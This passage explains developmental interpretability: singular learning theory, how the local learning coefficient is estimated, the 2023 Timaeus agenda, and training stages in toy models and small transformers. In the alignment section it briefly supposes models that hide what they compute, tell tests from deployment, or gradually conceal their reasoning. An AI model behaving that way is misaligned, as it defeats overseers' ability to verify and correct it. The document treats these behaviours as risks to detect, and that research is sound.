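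Chen and colleagues calculated the loss and λ of solutions in the toy model of superposition, where Elhage and colleagues had seen sudden drops in the loss. Their version compresses six features into two dimensions. In one solution, the directions that represent five of the features form a regular pentagon, and the sixth feature is left out. In another, all six form a hexagon. The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and λ = 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and λ = 8.5. The hexagon's λ is higher by 1.5 because representing the sixth feature fixes three parameters that were free in the pentagon, and each adds 1/2.

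They used these values and an estimate of how much the prior favors each solution to predict a switch at about 600 data points. They then sampled from the actual posterior at many dataset sizes, using ten datasets of each size, and found that it moved from pentagons to hexagons between 600 and 700 points. This is close agreement for a formula that is exact only in the limit of infinite data. But the agreement depends on the formula's smaller terms. Without the prior's contribution, the formula predicts a switch near 445 points.

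Those smaller terms also allow an exception to the rule. Lee and colleagues describe a second type of transition, between solutions with equal loss. Since nL is the same for both, the less complex solution is preferred once there is enough data, even if the smaller terms favored the other at first. Complexity then falls at the transition. A drop in the learning coefficient during training is therefore compatible with the theory, which makes the theory harder to refute from the direction of change alone.

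*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes a consequence of the first type of transition for AI alignment. Suppose the training data specifies the intended behavior perfectly, so the intended solution has the lowest loss. If a cruder solution is much simpler and follows the intended rule on most examples, a Bayesian learner will still prefer it until n / log n passes the threshold. Better data would not necessarily prevent this, because the learner prefers the cruder solution for its simplicity, not because of errors in the data.

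### Estimating the LLC in a real network

Mathematicians can calculate λ exactly for only a few types of model. Lau and colleagues introduced a way to estimate it for other networks by sampling. The method starts at the trained parameters w*, moves around nearby at random, and measures how much the loss rises on average. If many nearby settings are equally good, the loss rises little and the estimate is low.

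The usual sampling method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Each step moves the parameters downhill on a small batch of data, pulls them slightly back toward w*, and adds a random displacement. It costs about as much as a step of SGD. After many steps, the visited settings approximate a distribution proportional to

e^(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

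where β controls how strongly the sampler prefers low loss, and γ controls how strongly the pull keeps it near w*. The estimate is then

λ̂(w*) = nβ × [average of L(w) over the samples − L(w*)], with β = 1/log n

Multiplying the average rise in loss by nβ gives each direction's contribution to the LLC. In a bowl-shaped direction, the average rise is 1/(2nβ), so the contribution is 1/2. The bowl's steepness doesn't affect this, because the sampler moves farther in a shallower bowl. In a direction where the loss rises as a fourth power, the average rise is 1/(4nβ), so the contribution is 1/4. A perfectly flat direction contributes zero. These are the same contributions as in the definition by volume. With a million data points, nβ is about 72,400, so an average rise of 0.001 in the loss would mean an LLC of about 72.

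Lau and colleagues tested the estimate on deep linear networks, in which every layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. A single matrix could compute anything such a network can, but the network's loss landscape is complicated, and there is an exact formula for its learning coefficient. The estimates were close to the exact values in randomly generated networks with up to 100 million parameters. This is good evidence that the method can work at scale, though the researchers tuned the sampling settings separately for each range of sizes.

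For most networks there is no exact value to tune against, and the settings can distort the result in several ways:

- **Step size.** If the steps are too small, the sampler does not explore far enough and the estimate is too low. If they are too large, numerical errors push the estimate up, sometimes to infinity. Lau and colleagues consider this the most important setting.
- **Number of steps.** The loss must level off before one starts averaging. Even a slow upward drift can mean that the estimate is much too low.
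- **Pull toward w\*.** If the pull is too strong, it drowns out the loss landscape. If it is too weak, the sampler may escape to a region of lower loss, which can make the estimate negative.

Better samplers reduce some of these problems. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared several on deep linear networks and found that samplers that adapt their step size to each parameter gave more accurate estimates. Researchers often depart from the recommended β. For a small transformer, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used nβ = 30, chosen after trying a range of settings. The formula β = 1/log n would give that value for a dataset of only about 150 points.

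The absolute value of an estimate therefore means little for most networks, and Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates made with the same settings. They did this with ResNet18, an image classifier, and found that higher learning rates and smaller batches led to lower LLC estimates and better accuracy on new images. Training loss had fallen to zero in most of these runs, so it could not have distinguished them.

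Sampling is also difficult in very large models. Ji and colleagues examined Pythia-1B, a public language model with about a billion parameters. With the usual settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer exploring the neighborhood of the trained model. When the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough to preserve the predictions, it almost entirely determined the samples. They instead changed one component of the model at a time and kept only samples that preserved the model's predictions.

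They also give a formula for what the estimate measures when the landscape is approximately a bowl. If the pull confines the sampler to a radius of about r, a direction with curvature μ contributes

½ × nβr²μ / (1 + nβr²μ)

A direction much steeper than 1/(nβr²) adds about 1/2 to the estimate, and a much shallower one adds almost nothing. The estimate is therefore roughly half the number of directions steeper than a threshold set by the researcher, and the same network can have different estimates at different thresholds.

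Developmental interpretability faces another problem because it applies the estimate to checkpoints from the middle of training. The LLC describes a minimum of the loss, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) notes that the estimate can be read as approximating the LLC near any local minimum. But a network that is still learning may be near a saddle point, where the loss goes up in some directions and down in others. The volume of settings with loss below that of the saddle does not shrink to zero, so the definition of the LLC no longer applies. Levine lists finding the right replacement for it as an open problem. The sampling procedure still produces a number at such a checkpoint, and a jump in that number may well mark a real change, but the theorems do not guarantee that the number is a learning coefficient.

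### From data points to training steps

The derivation depends on n, the number of data points a Bayesian learner has seen, but training increases the number of SGD steps instead. Chen and colleagues, for example, trained networks on a fixed set of 1,000 data points, going through it 4,500 times. Some networks settled on one plateau after another and changed shape in between, even though the Bayesian posterior for those 1,000 points would have stayed the same throughout.

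A posterior also covers all of parameter space, so when the free energies cross, probability moves from A to B however far apart they are. SGD has one setting of the parameters at a time and has to travel from A to B through the points between them. If a region of high loss is in the way, it may never arrive. The switch from pentagon to hexagon, which the theory predicted well for the posterior, did not appear in any of Chen and colleagues' training runs. They suggest it may happen, but with low probability at each step.

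To apply the theory to training, researchers add the hypothesis that the solutions SGD prefers at step t are those the posterior would prefer for some n, and that this n increases with t. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues state this hypothesis explicitly. Reasons to take it seriously include a result by Khan and Rue, cited by Levine, that derives SGD as an approximation to a Bayesian update. But Watanabe's theorems do not imply the hypothesis, and whether SGD behaves this way is an empirical question. Lee and colleagues describe developmental interpretability as a procedure for working around this gap. Researchers model training as if it were Bayesian learning, use the theory to predict stages, and then check the predictions in networks trained in the ordinary way.

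## What did the founding agenda of July 2023 propose?

The founding agenda proposed to explain a trained neural network through the phase transitions that occurred during training. Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and van Wingerden wrote it as a short outline to mark the end of the 2023 summit. It combined a hypothesis about how much of a network's structure forms in phase transitions with a conjecture that SLT describes them. The four gave themselves six months to find out whether the idea was workable.

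### Three reasons to study phase transitions

Hoogland and colleagues began by pointing out that phase transitions exist. Besides induction heads, the toy models of superposition and AlphaZero, they cited two papers from 2023. Michaud and colleagues had proposed that networks acquire skills in discrete pieces, so a smooth loss curve could be the sum of many small drops. Simon and colleagues had found that some networks that learn from unlabeled data do so in steps. These examples come from several kinds of network, but they don't show how much learning happens without a phase transition.

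The founders also expected transitions to be easy to find. Physicists can detect when a heated magnet is about to lose its magnetism without tracking individual atoms, because its response to a weak outside magnetic field grows enormously as it nears the transition temperature. SLT offered two quantities to monitor in a network, the learning coefficient and the singular fluctuation. The latter measures roughly how much the loss on individual data points varies across the posterior. The founders admitted that they didn't know how to invent finer measures, or what kind of mathematical object the emerging structure was.

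Their third reason was that transitions might be universal. Near a second-order transition, very different materials can follow the same laws, and physicists group such transitions into universality classes. If transitions in networks fell into classes too, researchers could apply what they learned from one network to many others.

The physics supports the last two reasons less than it seems to, because diverging responses and universality classes are features of continuous, second-order transitions. The free energy formula predicts sudden jumps of the posterior, which Murfet described as first-order in the discussion below *Announcing Timaeus*, and first-order transitions need not have either feature. The learning coefficient can still reveal a first-order transition, because it differs between the old and new solutions, but only experiments could show whether transitions are easy to detect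 or similar across networks.

### The hypothesis and the conjecture

Hoogland and colleagues' working hypothesis was that enough of a network's knowledge and computation forms in phase transitions for these to be "a valid organizing principle for interpretability". They did not believe that all of it does, and the hypothesis allows for a good deal of gradual learning. But they didn't say how much is enough, so no single measurement could refute the hypothesis. One can only judge it by whether knowing a network's transitions helps people understand the network better.

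The founders made a stronger claim in a proposal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to fund. They wrote that they had empirical and theoretical reasons to believe that phase transitions "dominate the training process". But Murfet said on AXRP in 2024 that a year earlier the group had been skeptical that the transitions in the theory mattered for real deep learning. The free energy formula leaves out smaller terms, and he thought these could have prevented the predicted transitions even in toy networks.

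Hoogland and colleagues conjectured that most of what deep learning researchers call phase transitions during training are phase transitions in SLT's sense. This is far from obvious, because SLT's transitions happen to the posterior, not to a single training run. They acknowledged that physicists have no meaningful notion of a phase transition in a single particle, the closest counterpart of a single run. But they argued that the two kinds of transition have a common cause, the geometry of the loss landscape, which determines both the path of SGD and the posterior's transitions. They said they had verified the details by hand in the toy models of superposition. In the published version of that work, however, the switch from pentagon to hexagon occurred in the posterior but in none of the training runs.

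A reader of *Announcing Timaeus* doubted that anyone had established such transitions outside toy networks, and Murfet replied by explaining how to test the conjecture. Suppose a training run stays near solution A and then moves to solution B, which has a lower loss. With enough data, the posterior will also switch from A to B if B has the higher local learning coefficient. Researchers can estimate the coefficient before and after the change, and a rise is evidence that a Bayesian transition exists. Murfet agreed that nobody had yet established such transitions in larger networks, but was reasonably confident that they exist.

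This test is lenient because we would expect a network to become more accurate and more complex as it learns, whatever the mechanism. A rise in the coefficient suggests that an ideal Bayesian learner would make the same switch at some dataset size, but it does not suggest that this explains why SGD switched when it did.

The hypothesis and the conjecture could also fail separately. Dividing training into steps would still help researchers if most structure formed in sudden steps that SLT could not describe. If transitions were rare, SLT would apply to only a small part of learning, even if it described every transition correctly. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed the agenda favorably, doubted that phase transitions should be its central focus.

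### A modest aim and an ambitious one

Hoogland and colleagues distinguished a "mundane" goal from a "profound" one. The mundane goal was to detect when a network's structure changes during training, locate the change in a subset of the weights, and work out how it relates to existing structures. For example, a researcher might see the learning coefficient rise between two checkpoints, trace most of the change to one attention head, and find that this head depends on another that formed earlier. The researcher wouldn't yet know what the head computes, but would know to study it with the tools of mechanistic interpretability. That would save labor and so reduce the "alignment tax", the extra resources needed to make an AI system safe.

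The deeper goal was to recover the "program" that a trained network runs. The founders expected the history of phase transitions to supply the program's form, and less universal, more perceptual knowledge to supply its content. In an image classifier, for instance, the form might include how the network combines parts into objects, and the content might include what fur looks like.

They took the idea from the Curry–Howard correspondence, a discovery in logic that proofs and programs have the same structure. To prove that "A and B" implies "B and A", we assume "A and B", extract B, extract A, and join them in the new order. A program that swaps a pair of items receives the pair, takes out the second item, takes out the first, and returns them as a new pair. Every step of the proof matches an operation of the program, so the program is also a transcript of how someone built the proof from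 basic rules. The founders hoped to read the history of a network's training as a similar transcript, with each phase transition serving as a rule of deduction.

They offered this only as a "guiding intuition", and it has obvious gaps. Logicians fix their rules in advance, but nobody has a list of the possible transitions in a network. The final weights of a network also don't contain the whole record of its construction, as a program in this correspondence does.

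The preliminary work that the founders cited concerns Turing machines, idealized computers that follow a table of instructions. In *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021) replaced each entry in the table with a probability distribution, from which the simulated machine draws an instruction at random whenever it consults that entry. Ordinary programs, which can't normally change by small amounts, then become points in a continuous space. The loss on that space measures how far a machine's outputs are from the correct ones, and every program that solves the task is a singularity of the loss. Clift and colleagues sampled from the posterior and estimated the learning coefficient for two simple tasks, one of which was detecting whether a string contains the letter A.

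Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, later showed how the geometry around such a point reflects the structure of the program. For each table entry i and input x, they count the ways in which misreading that entry once would make the output wrong, and call this number gᵢ(x). The curvature at the program is then

½ ∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = average over inputs of gᵢ(x) gⱼ(x)

where H is a polynomial with the same local geometry as the loss. Suppose a program handles two kinds of input with separate parts of its table. Entries from different parts never matter for the same input, so their product is always zero, and the separation appears in the geometry as a block of zeros. Two programs that compute the same function in different ways can have different geometries, so a Bayesian learner can prefer one to the other.

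The preference depends on more than program length. Murfet and Troiani found that a program's ability to correct its own errors lowers the upper bound on its learning coefficient. On AXRP, Murfet gave the intuition that short instructions are no use if they are too fragile to carry out reliably. Murfet speculated that neural networks might have a similar bias, since language models sometimes contain backup attention heads that take over when another head fails.

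This work gives the ambitious aim some mathematical substance, but it relates a finished program to the geometry at one point. It does not reconstruct a program from a series of transitions, and it concerns noisy Turing machines, not trained neural networks. Murfet and Troiani also note that there is no general definition of a program's internal structure to compare the geometry with, so they have to argue from examples.

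### The case for AI alignment

Many proposals for aligning advanced AI assume progress in interpretability. Hoogland and colleagues' examples of such progress include finding out whether a model computes an answer and then conceals it, or whether it can distinguish training from deployment. Even with ordinary software, checking inputs and outputs is generally not enough to guarantee what a program will do. The problem is worse with a model that recognizes tests, because it could behave well on all of them.

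Developmental interpretability was meant to help by catching dangerous structures as they form. *Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, 2023), an index page for the agenda, described the aim as tools for "detecting, locating, interpreting, and preventing" the sudden onset of dangerous capabilities. In the ideal case, developers would notice a transition, recognize that the model was becoming deceptive, and either end the training run or intervene to stop the structure from forming.

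To do this, developers would have to detect the new structure, understand it quickly enough to act, and know what change to the training would prevent it. The 2023 plan covered detection and analysis but included no experiments on steering a network's development. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues gave steering more attention in 2025, arguing that most alignment methods already shape a model's structure indirectly, through its training data.

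Mikhail Samin, commenting on the post by Hoogland and colleagues, raised another difficulty by asking whether researchers could identify a transition before it happened. Samin gave the example of grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and much later suddenly starts to generalize. Samin suspected that the general algorithm forms gradually inside the network before it has much effect on performance. Murfet replied that performance on training and test data is a lagging indicator, and that in the toy models the learning coefficient seemed to reveal a transition earlier, but did not know whether this would be early enough to detect a structure when it starts to form.

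The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought that Hoogland and colleagues had undersold their case. He argued that a network changes slowly and continuously between phase transitions, so people watching it can see well in advance where its behavior is heading. At a phase transition, the network changes suddenly and extrapolation fails. He concluded that transitions matter most for safety, even if they account for little of what the network learns.

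Wentworth's version does not depend on how much structure forms in transitions, because one sudden and dangerous change would justify looking for them. But it assumes that transitions are fast, and Timaeus reported in February 2024 that a transition in SLT's sense need not be fast in training steps. It also assumes that slow changes are visible, but observers might not notice a model gradually becoming better at concealing its reasoning. Wentworth called the argument "hand-wavy", and it is a better reason to watch for sudden changes than to ignore gradual ones.

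### Four ways the agenda could fail

Hoogland and colleagues listed four ways their agenda could fail. One was that phase transitions might be too infrequent. Induction heads might form in a phase transition while nearly everything else a language model learns, such as facts and the meanings of words, accumulates gradually. Researchers could then learn almost nothing about the rest of the model from the few distinct transitions in its training.

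Transitions might instead be too frequent. If some small group of weights reorganized itself every few steps, the list of transitions could be as hard to read as the list of weights, with no way to tell which entries were important. In the discussion of *Announcing Timaeus*, Murfet expected transitions to come in many sizes, from a single feature entering superposition to the onset of in-context learning, but didn't think the small ones would swamp researchers, because they are hard to see. The greater worry was a gap in the range of sizes, where researchers might easily find a few big transitions, which may not need new theory, while every transition that matters for alignment is too small to study without a great deal of computation.

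A third possibility was that transitions are too large. If every layer changed at once when a model learned arithmetic, for example, researchers would have to reinterpret the whole network after each transition, and studying its history would save no work. The founders thought there was substantial evidence against this. They noted that networks can perform very well even when training can move their parameters in only a few directions. However, moving in a single direction can change every weight slightly, so this doesn't show that the changes are confined to one part of the network. The founders also cited pruning, in which engineers delete many of a network's weights with little loss of performance. This is more relevant to whether a small part of the network is responsible for its performance.

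Finally, the structures might be too isolated from one another. A researcher might use separate transitions to explain how a model copies repeated phrases, matches brackets and counts spaces, yet not know how these abilities combine when the model writes a computer program. The researcher would have explained parts of the model without gaining a quantitative understanding of the whole.

All four possibilities concern the number, size and connections of transitions. The list omits the possibility that networks learn in convenient stages but SLT is the wrong theory of those stages. It also omits a doubt that *Announcing Timaeus* raised three months later, as part of the strongest critique the founders knew: even if phase transitions are common, they may not be a good target for alignment, since the values or capabilities that people worry about could develop in some other way.

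### Six months of sanity checks

The plan had two phases. In the first, which was to last six months, Hoogland and colleagues would build a library of phase transitions during training and analyze each one with existing tools. In the second, which had no time limit, they would develop new theory and measurements to learn more about the structures that form.

They would first finish their analysis of the toy models of superposition, then do the same for induction heads. Next would come networks in which other researchers had already found circuits, in fields from vision to code. For each network, they planned to look for transitions using the loss and the quantities from SLT, save checkpoints around them, and examine those checkpoints with mechanistic interpretability. They would then compare the results with the circuits in the finished network. If the known circuits had formed at the detected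 transitions, that would be good evidence for the approach.

The agenda also proposed sorting the weights at each transition into state variables, control variables and irrelevant ones. These terms come from catastrophe theory. If a valley slowly flattens until a ball resting in it rolls away, the ball's position is the state variable, and whatever flattens the valley is the control variable. By analogy, some weights in a network might change abruptly because others had drifted past a threshold.

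*Open Call for Research Assistants in Developmental Interpretability* (2023), an advertisement from August, listed a wide range of projects. They included studying simple language models trained on children's stories, possibly extending to the larger Pythia models, and a network that learns to play the board game Othello. Another project used tasks such as modular arithmetic, where researchers already know that the solution has several parts and could check whether those parts appear in the geometry. The budget for assistants was $70,000, divided among one to four people.

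In their proposal on Manifund, the founders asked donors to pay for this first phase. The proposal also included a fellowship to assess confidentially whether the research could speed up AI capabilities. The founders considered that risk quite low for the next year but were less sure about the longer term. They expected to confirm within the six months that the program was viable, and hoped for concrete new alignment techniques within two years.

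The agenda promised a "clear idea of whether developmental interpretability has legs" by the end of the first phase, but did not specify what results would count against it. A library of known transitions could show that SLT's tools detect them, but not how much structure forms outside transitions, which was the main uncertainty in the hypothesis. In February 2024, Timaeus judged that it had validated the basic premises.

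## Do networks form their structure in identifiable stages?

Small networks form some of their main structures in recognizable stages, but the number of stages depends partly on how researchers draw the boundaries. The clearest case is the toy model of superposition, where mathematicians can calculate the solutions that a network moves between. In small transformers, the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) levels off or changes direction around when new abilities appear, and the pattern is broadly similar across training runs. Many of these changes are gradual, so the researchers who found them stopped calling them phase transitions.

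### Polygons in the toy model of superposition

The toy model that Chen and colleagues studied, with six features and two dimensions, computes:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of features, and b is a list of constants called biases, one for each output. W has six columns, which can be drawn as arrows in a plane. In the training data, only one feature is active at a time, with a strength between 0 and 1. This simplification gave the researchers an exact formula for the loss, which they used to prove that certain regular polygons of arrows are critical points, where the loss has no slope in any direction. They cataloged 18 families of critical points, which differ in the number of corners and in the biases.

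With this catalog, they could identify a network's solution whenever its loss leveled off. They started one set of training runs at a slightly perturbed square so that the runs would pass through several high-loss solutions. They started another 400 runs from settings drawn from the Bayesian posterior for a dataset of 100 points. In both sets, the loss stayed for long periods on plateaus that matched the cataloged critical points.

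The longest series of transitions passed through two versions of the square, then a pentagon, then a modified pentagon. The network always outputs zero for the sixth feature in the ordinary pentagon, but in the modified one it always outputs the feature's average value, 1/12 (the feature is active one-sixth of the time, with an average strength of one-half). This change lowers the loss by about a tenth, to 0.06180, and raises the learning coefficient by 1.5. In every transition the researchers saw, the estimated LLC rose when the loss dropped, so the two curves look like "opposing staircases".

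Chen and colleagues proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that whenever a network moves from one solution to another during training, there is also a Bayesian phase transition between the same two solutions. Their analysis supported the hypothesis for all but two of the observed transitions. The results for those two, both between versions of the square, were inconclusive.

The converse does not hold, since no training run switched from pentagon to hexagon as the posterior did. The catalog therefore shows where training can pause, but not which solution a given run will reach. The LLC estimates were also imperfect. They were negative for the solutions with the most freedom, although they still ranked the solutions correctly.

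### Five stages in a small language model

Nobody can list a language model's solutions in advance, so in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) started from the LLC. They estimated it throughout training, divided the run wherever the curve leveled off, and then looked for changes in the model that matched the divisions.

Their two-layer language model, with about 3 million parameters, trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens of varied text. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 10 steps and used every tenth one for most of the analysis. They found five stages:

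| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC | What forms or improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Prediction from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common phrases of three or four tokens; use of a token's position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
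| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

The boundary at 900 steps is the best supported. In LM1 the model learns bigrams, the frequencies with which one token follows another. Its predictions are closest to the true bigram frequencies around the boundary, where they come within 0.3 of the lowest possible loss on this measure. After that, the model begins to use more of the text than the current token. Deleting its information about each token's position makes almost no difference before the boundary and does increasing harm afterward. These two separate measurements don't use the LLC, so their agreement suggests that the boundary marks a real change.

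A one-layer model gives further support. At the 900-step checkpoint, it reached its best bigram score, began using position and started to improve on common phrases. But this was the second boundary in its LLC curve, because the LLC estimate had also fallen between steps 400 and 900. Hoogland and colleagues did not closely investigate why it fell.

To test whether the model learns phrases in LM2, they took 1,000 common sequences of a given length and measured the loss on the last token. They compared this with the loss at the same position in ordinary text, so that a general improvement in prediction would not count as learning phrases. The model improved sharply on sequences of three and four tokens. For example, it got better at completing "Linux" and "Python", which its small vocabulary splits into several tokens.

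The induction circuit forms over LM3 and LM4. On random sequences, two heads in the first layer attend more and more to the preceding token from LM3 onward. During LM4, two heads in the second layer begin attending to earlier occurrences of the current token. In-context learning, measured by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, improves at the same time. On the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, the model gets better at completing the surname "Dursley" once it has appeared.

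These structures can develop across more than one stage. The heads that will form the induction circuit begin to read from and write to the same part of the network's internal space during LM2, before their attention patterns change. The previous-token heads keep strengthening through LM4. The table shows when each structure becomes prominent, but a structure may start forming earlier and finish later.

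Most of the stage boundaries would be hard to find from the loss alone. About four-fifths of the total fall in loss happens in LM1 and LM2, and although the curve has a noticeable bump after the LLC falls in LM3, it has no series of plateaus like the one in the toy model.

The fall in the LLC during LM3 is the strangest feature of the table, because the loss falls too, and the usual Bayesian phase transition replaces a simpler solution with a more accurate but more complex one. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the fall in the LLC may be related to interactions between heads. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* (2024), a post that accompanied the paper, calls it "mysterious".

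### A regression model that becomes simpler

The second model in the study is smaller, with about 50,000 parameters, but its LLC falls much further. It learns linear regression in context. Each training sequence has its own four hidden weights. The model receives inputs of four numbers, each followed by the weighted sum of those numbers plus noise, and has to predict the sum for each input from the examples before it. Researchers know the best possible method for this task, so they can compare the model with it exactly. The model trained for 500,000 steps, with new sequences in each batch.

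The LLC curve again gave five stages, LR1 to LR5. In LR1, the first 1,000 steps, the model learned to predict roughly zero for everything. The hidden weights average zero, so this is the best prediction it can make without using the examples. The language model similarly learned bigrams, which ignore most of the context, before it learned to use that context. In LR2, which lasted until step 40,000, the model learned to infer the rule from the examples. The loss fell by 2.21 and the estimated LLC rose by 149.

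The LLC then fell by 12.3 in LR3 and by 44.1 in LR4, losing about a third of what it had gained. These two stages lasted 280,000 steps, more than half of the training run, but the loss improved by only 0.12. During them, many weights in the layer-normalization modules, which rescale the network's activations, went to zero, although no part of the training procedure explicitly rewarded small weights. In the final module, this meant that the model's prediction depended on only a handful of dimensions. Weights that multiply the unused dimensions can then vary without affecting the prediction, which lowers the LLC.

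The model also became more fragile. It kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on unusually large inputs, those drawn with more than about three times the normal variance. The average loss fell slightly throughout, so it would not have revealed this decline.

Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the vanishing weights explain part of the fall in the LLC. Their calculation applies exactly only if the weights reach zero, and in some modules they merely became small. It is also unclear why the model would take this path, since a Bayesian learner would not usually settle first on the more complex of two equally accurate solutions. The researchers leave a full explanation of stages in which the LLC falls as an open problem.

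### How much depends on the boundaries

To find the boundaries between stages, Hoogland and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the noisy LLC estimates and looked for places where it is flat against the logarithm of the training step. They used the logarithm because both the loss and the LLC change more slowly as training goes on. They acknowledge that the result is sensitive to the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the use of the logarithm, and the tolerance for treating a slope as flat. Once someone has made these choices, a program can find the boundaries without further human judgment.

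The tolerance affects some boundaries more than others. Where the LLC switches between rising and falling, its slope has to pass through zero. Where it rises on both sides, as it does between LM1 and LM2 and between LM4 and LM5, the slope may only come close to zero, so whether it counts as a boundary depends on the tolerance chosen. Both boundaries of LM3 are turning points, so they don't depend on that choice, but they exist only if the LLC really falls during LM3.

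The local learning coefficient does not fall during training in every run. Hoogland and colleagues trained the language model from five random seeds and reported LM1 through LM4 in every run. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, then trained three more models with the same setup and found that some runs had no LM3. The difference could come from the seeds or from error in the estimates, since the coefficient fell by only 1.57 in the original run. Previous-token heads and induction heads formed in all of Wang and colleagues' runs, so they appear more consistently than LM3, the stage that separates them.

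The end of training also varied, with the method dividing LM5 further in three of the original study's five runs. The researchers drew no conclusions from this because late estimates are noisy. The regression model was more consistent and showed all five stages in each of five runs. The repeated runs changed the random starting point and the order of the data. They did not test whether the stages also appear with a different architecture or different training data, and Hoogland and colleagues don't claim that the stages are universal.

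The boundaries also don't mark every change. During LR2, for example, the regression model stopped getting better at using later examples after about 23,000 steps but kept improving on early ones. Its performance on extreme inputs suggests further substages in LR2 and LR3. In the language model, the small vocabulary may have made the plateau at the end of LM1 more prominent, because each pair of tokens is more common when there are fewer tokens. Hoogland and colleagues expect the LLC of a whole network to reveal only large changes, such as the onset of in-context learning. The method could therefore miss most of the facts and word meanings a model learns, even if it finds five clear stages.

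Matching each stage with a change in behavior is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a model changes throughout training and someone with enough measurements could probably find a change in almost any long interval. A stricter test would compare the boundaries found with the LLC to boundaries placed at random. Agreement on timing, as at 900 steps, is more persuasive than an interpretable change somewhere between two boundaries.

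Other ways of finding the stages give mixed results. In the regression model, statistics based on the ordinary curvature of the loss showed only one of the four boundaries. In the language model, Wang and colleagues list total curvature, along with the LLC and behavioral tests, among the measures that consistently identify the boundaries. Their estimate of how many directions are curved did not do so consistently, but they considered the method too unreliable to support a conclusion.

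An early version of the study also used a second method, called essential dynamics. The researchers recorded a model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs at every checkpoint, reduced this record to a few dimensions, and looked for sharp turns in the resulting path. According to *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, two turns in the language model correspond to recognizable behaviors, which are learning when a word is complete, so that the next token should begin with a space, and induction. But a random walk produces similar curves, so the researchers counted a turn only if it appeared at the same time in several views of the path. The published paper uses only the LLC to divide training into stages.

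### From phase transitions to developmental stages

Under the founding agenda, researchers expected structure to form through phase transitions, a term that suggests sudden change. The stages in these models were mostly long. LM4 took 8,500 steps, about a sixth of the run, and LR4 took 194,000, nearly two-fifths. In February 2024, Timaeus reported that the new transitions were consistent with SLT's phase transitions but "not necessarily fast when measured in SGD steps". Its researchers therefore began to call them developmental stages, a term from developmental biology.

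This didn't contradict the theory, in which transitions are sudden with respect to the amount of data, not training steps. But there is no exact way to convert one into the other, so the theory doesn't predict how long a stage should last, and a stage's length isn't evidence for or against it.

*Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* defines a stage as a period whose patterns of change, organization and function differ qualitatively from those of other periods. A stage ends at a milestone, when some structure or behavior has finished forming. In the toy model, milestones are critical points of the loss, and a stage is the path from one to the next. The post acknowledges that this picture does not fit language models, whose loss does not pass through a series of plateaus and whose gradients never come close to zero.

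For the same reason, the post calls the use of LLC estimates throughout training "a slight sleight of hand". Its working hypothesis is that at a milestone, the model is at a critical point for some part of the data. At the end of LM1, for instance, small changes to the weights might no longer improve the model's bigram predictions but could still improve its predictions of longer phrases. This would explain why the LLC levels off there while the total loss continues to fall, but the hypothesis needs more theoretical work.

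The new term made the program's central claim easier to satisfy. A sudden jump is obvious however one plots it, but a gradual stage can have unclear boundaries. Timaeus also left the agenda's working hypothesis loose, predicting only that "enough important structure" would form in stages for developmental interpretability to be viable.

In March 2024, the accompanying post stated confidently that the results validated a major prediction of SLT. The published paper describes them only as "suggestive evidence" that the LLC and the development of structure are linked, and leaves the search for a causal connection to future work. The title of an earlier version said that degeneracy, the freedom of parameters to vary without affecting the loss, "drives" stagewise development, but the published title replaces "drives" with "and".

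### Attention heads on different schedules

A single LLC for the whole network can't show which part of it is changing, so Wang and colleagues introduced a refined version. Researchers can estimate it for one attention head by letting the sampler change only that head's weights. They can also measure the loss on a particular kind of text, such as computer code, to see how precisely the head's weights must be set for that text. Wang and colleagues applied both refinements to the 3-million-parameter language model.

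The curves for different heads looked alike at first but diverged as training continued. When the researchers grouped the curves automatically by shape, the groups matched the types of head they had identified by other means: previous-token heads, induction heads, a head that attends to the current token, and "multigram" heads, which store common sequences whose tokens need not be adjacent. Heads that compute differently therefore seem to develop differently. However, there were only eight curves per layer, and the researchers chose the number of groups by looking at the curves.

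In the second layer, the heads with the highest final values had memorized the most sequences, while those with the lowest followed simple rules such as induction or matching brackets. Here, heads that are simpler in SLT's sense also tend to be ones whose behavior a person could describe more briefly.

On ordinary text, the two induction heads had nearly identical refined LLCs at the end of training, but on code, one had a much higher value. This difference led the researchers to predict that that head would specialize in patterns common in code. When they disabled each head in turn, the network's predictions that worsened most without that head tended to involve punctuation and special characters, which supported their hypothesis.

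They also found a previously unknown circuit in this model. Early in training, the multigram heads in both layers store simple sequences independently. From around the end of LM3, the first-layer heads lose some of these sequences and begin passing information to the second-layer heads, which take on harder patterns. One second-layer head learns to close brackets. On text with nested brackets, the researchers replaced the output of the first-layer multigram heads with its average value, but only where it feeds into that head. This raised the loss only after the heads had changed roles, at about the predicted time. When the brackets were not nested, the first-layer heads made little difference by the end of training.

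This result shows that the five stages in the table are summaries of many overlapping changes. While the model as a whole is forming induction heads, other heads are switching from one function to another. Even the two induction heads develop in-context learning at different times.

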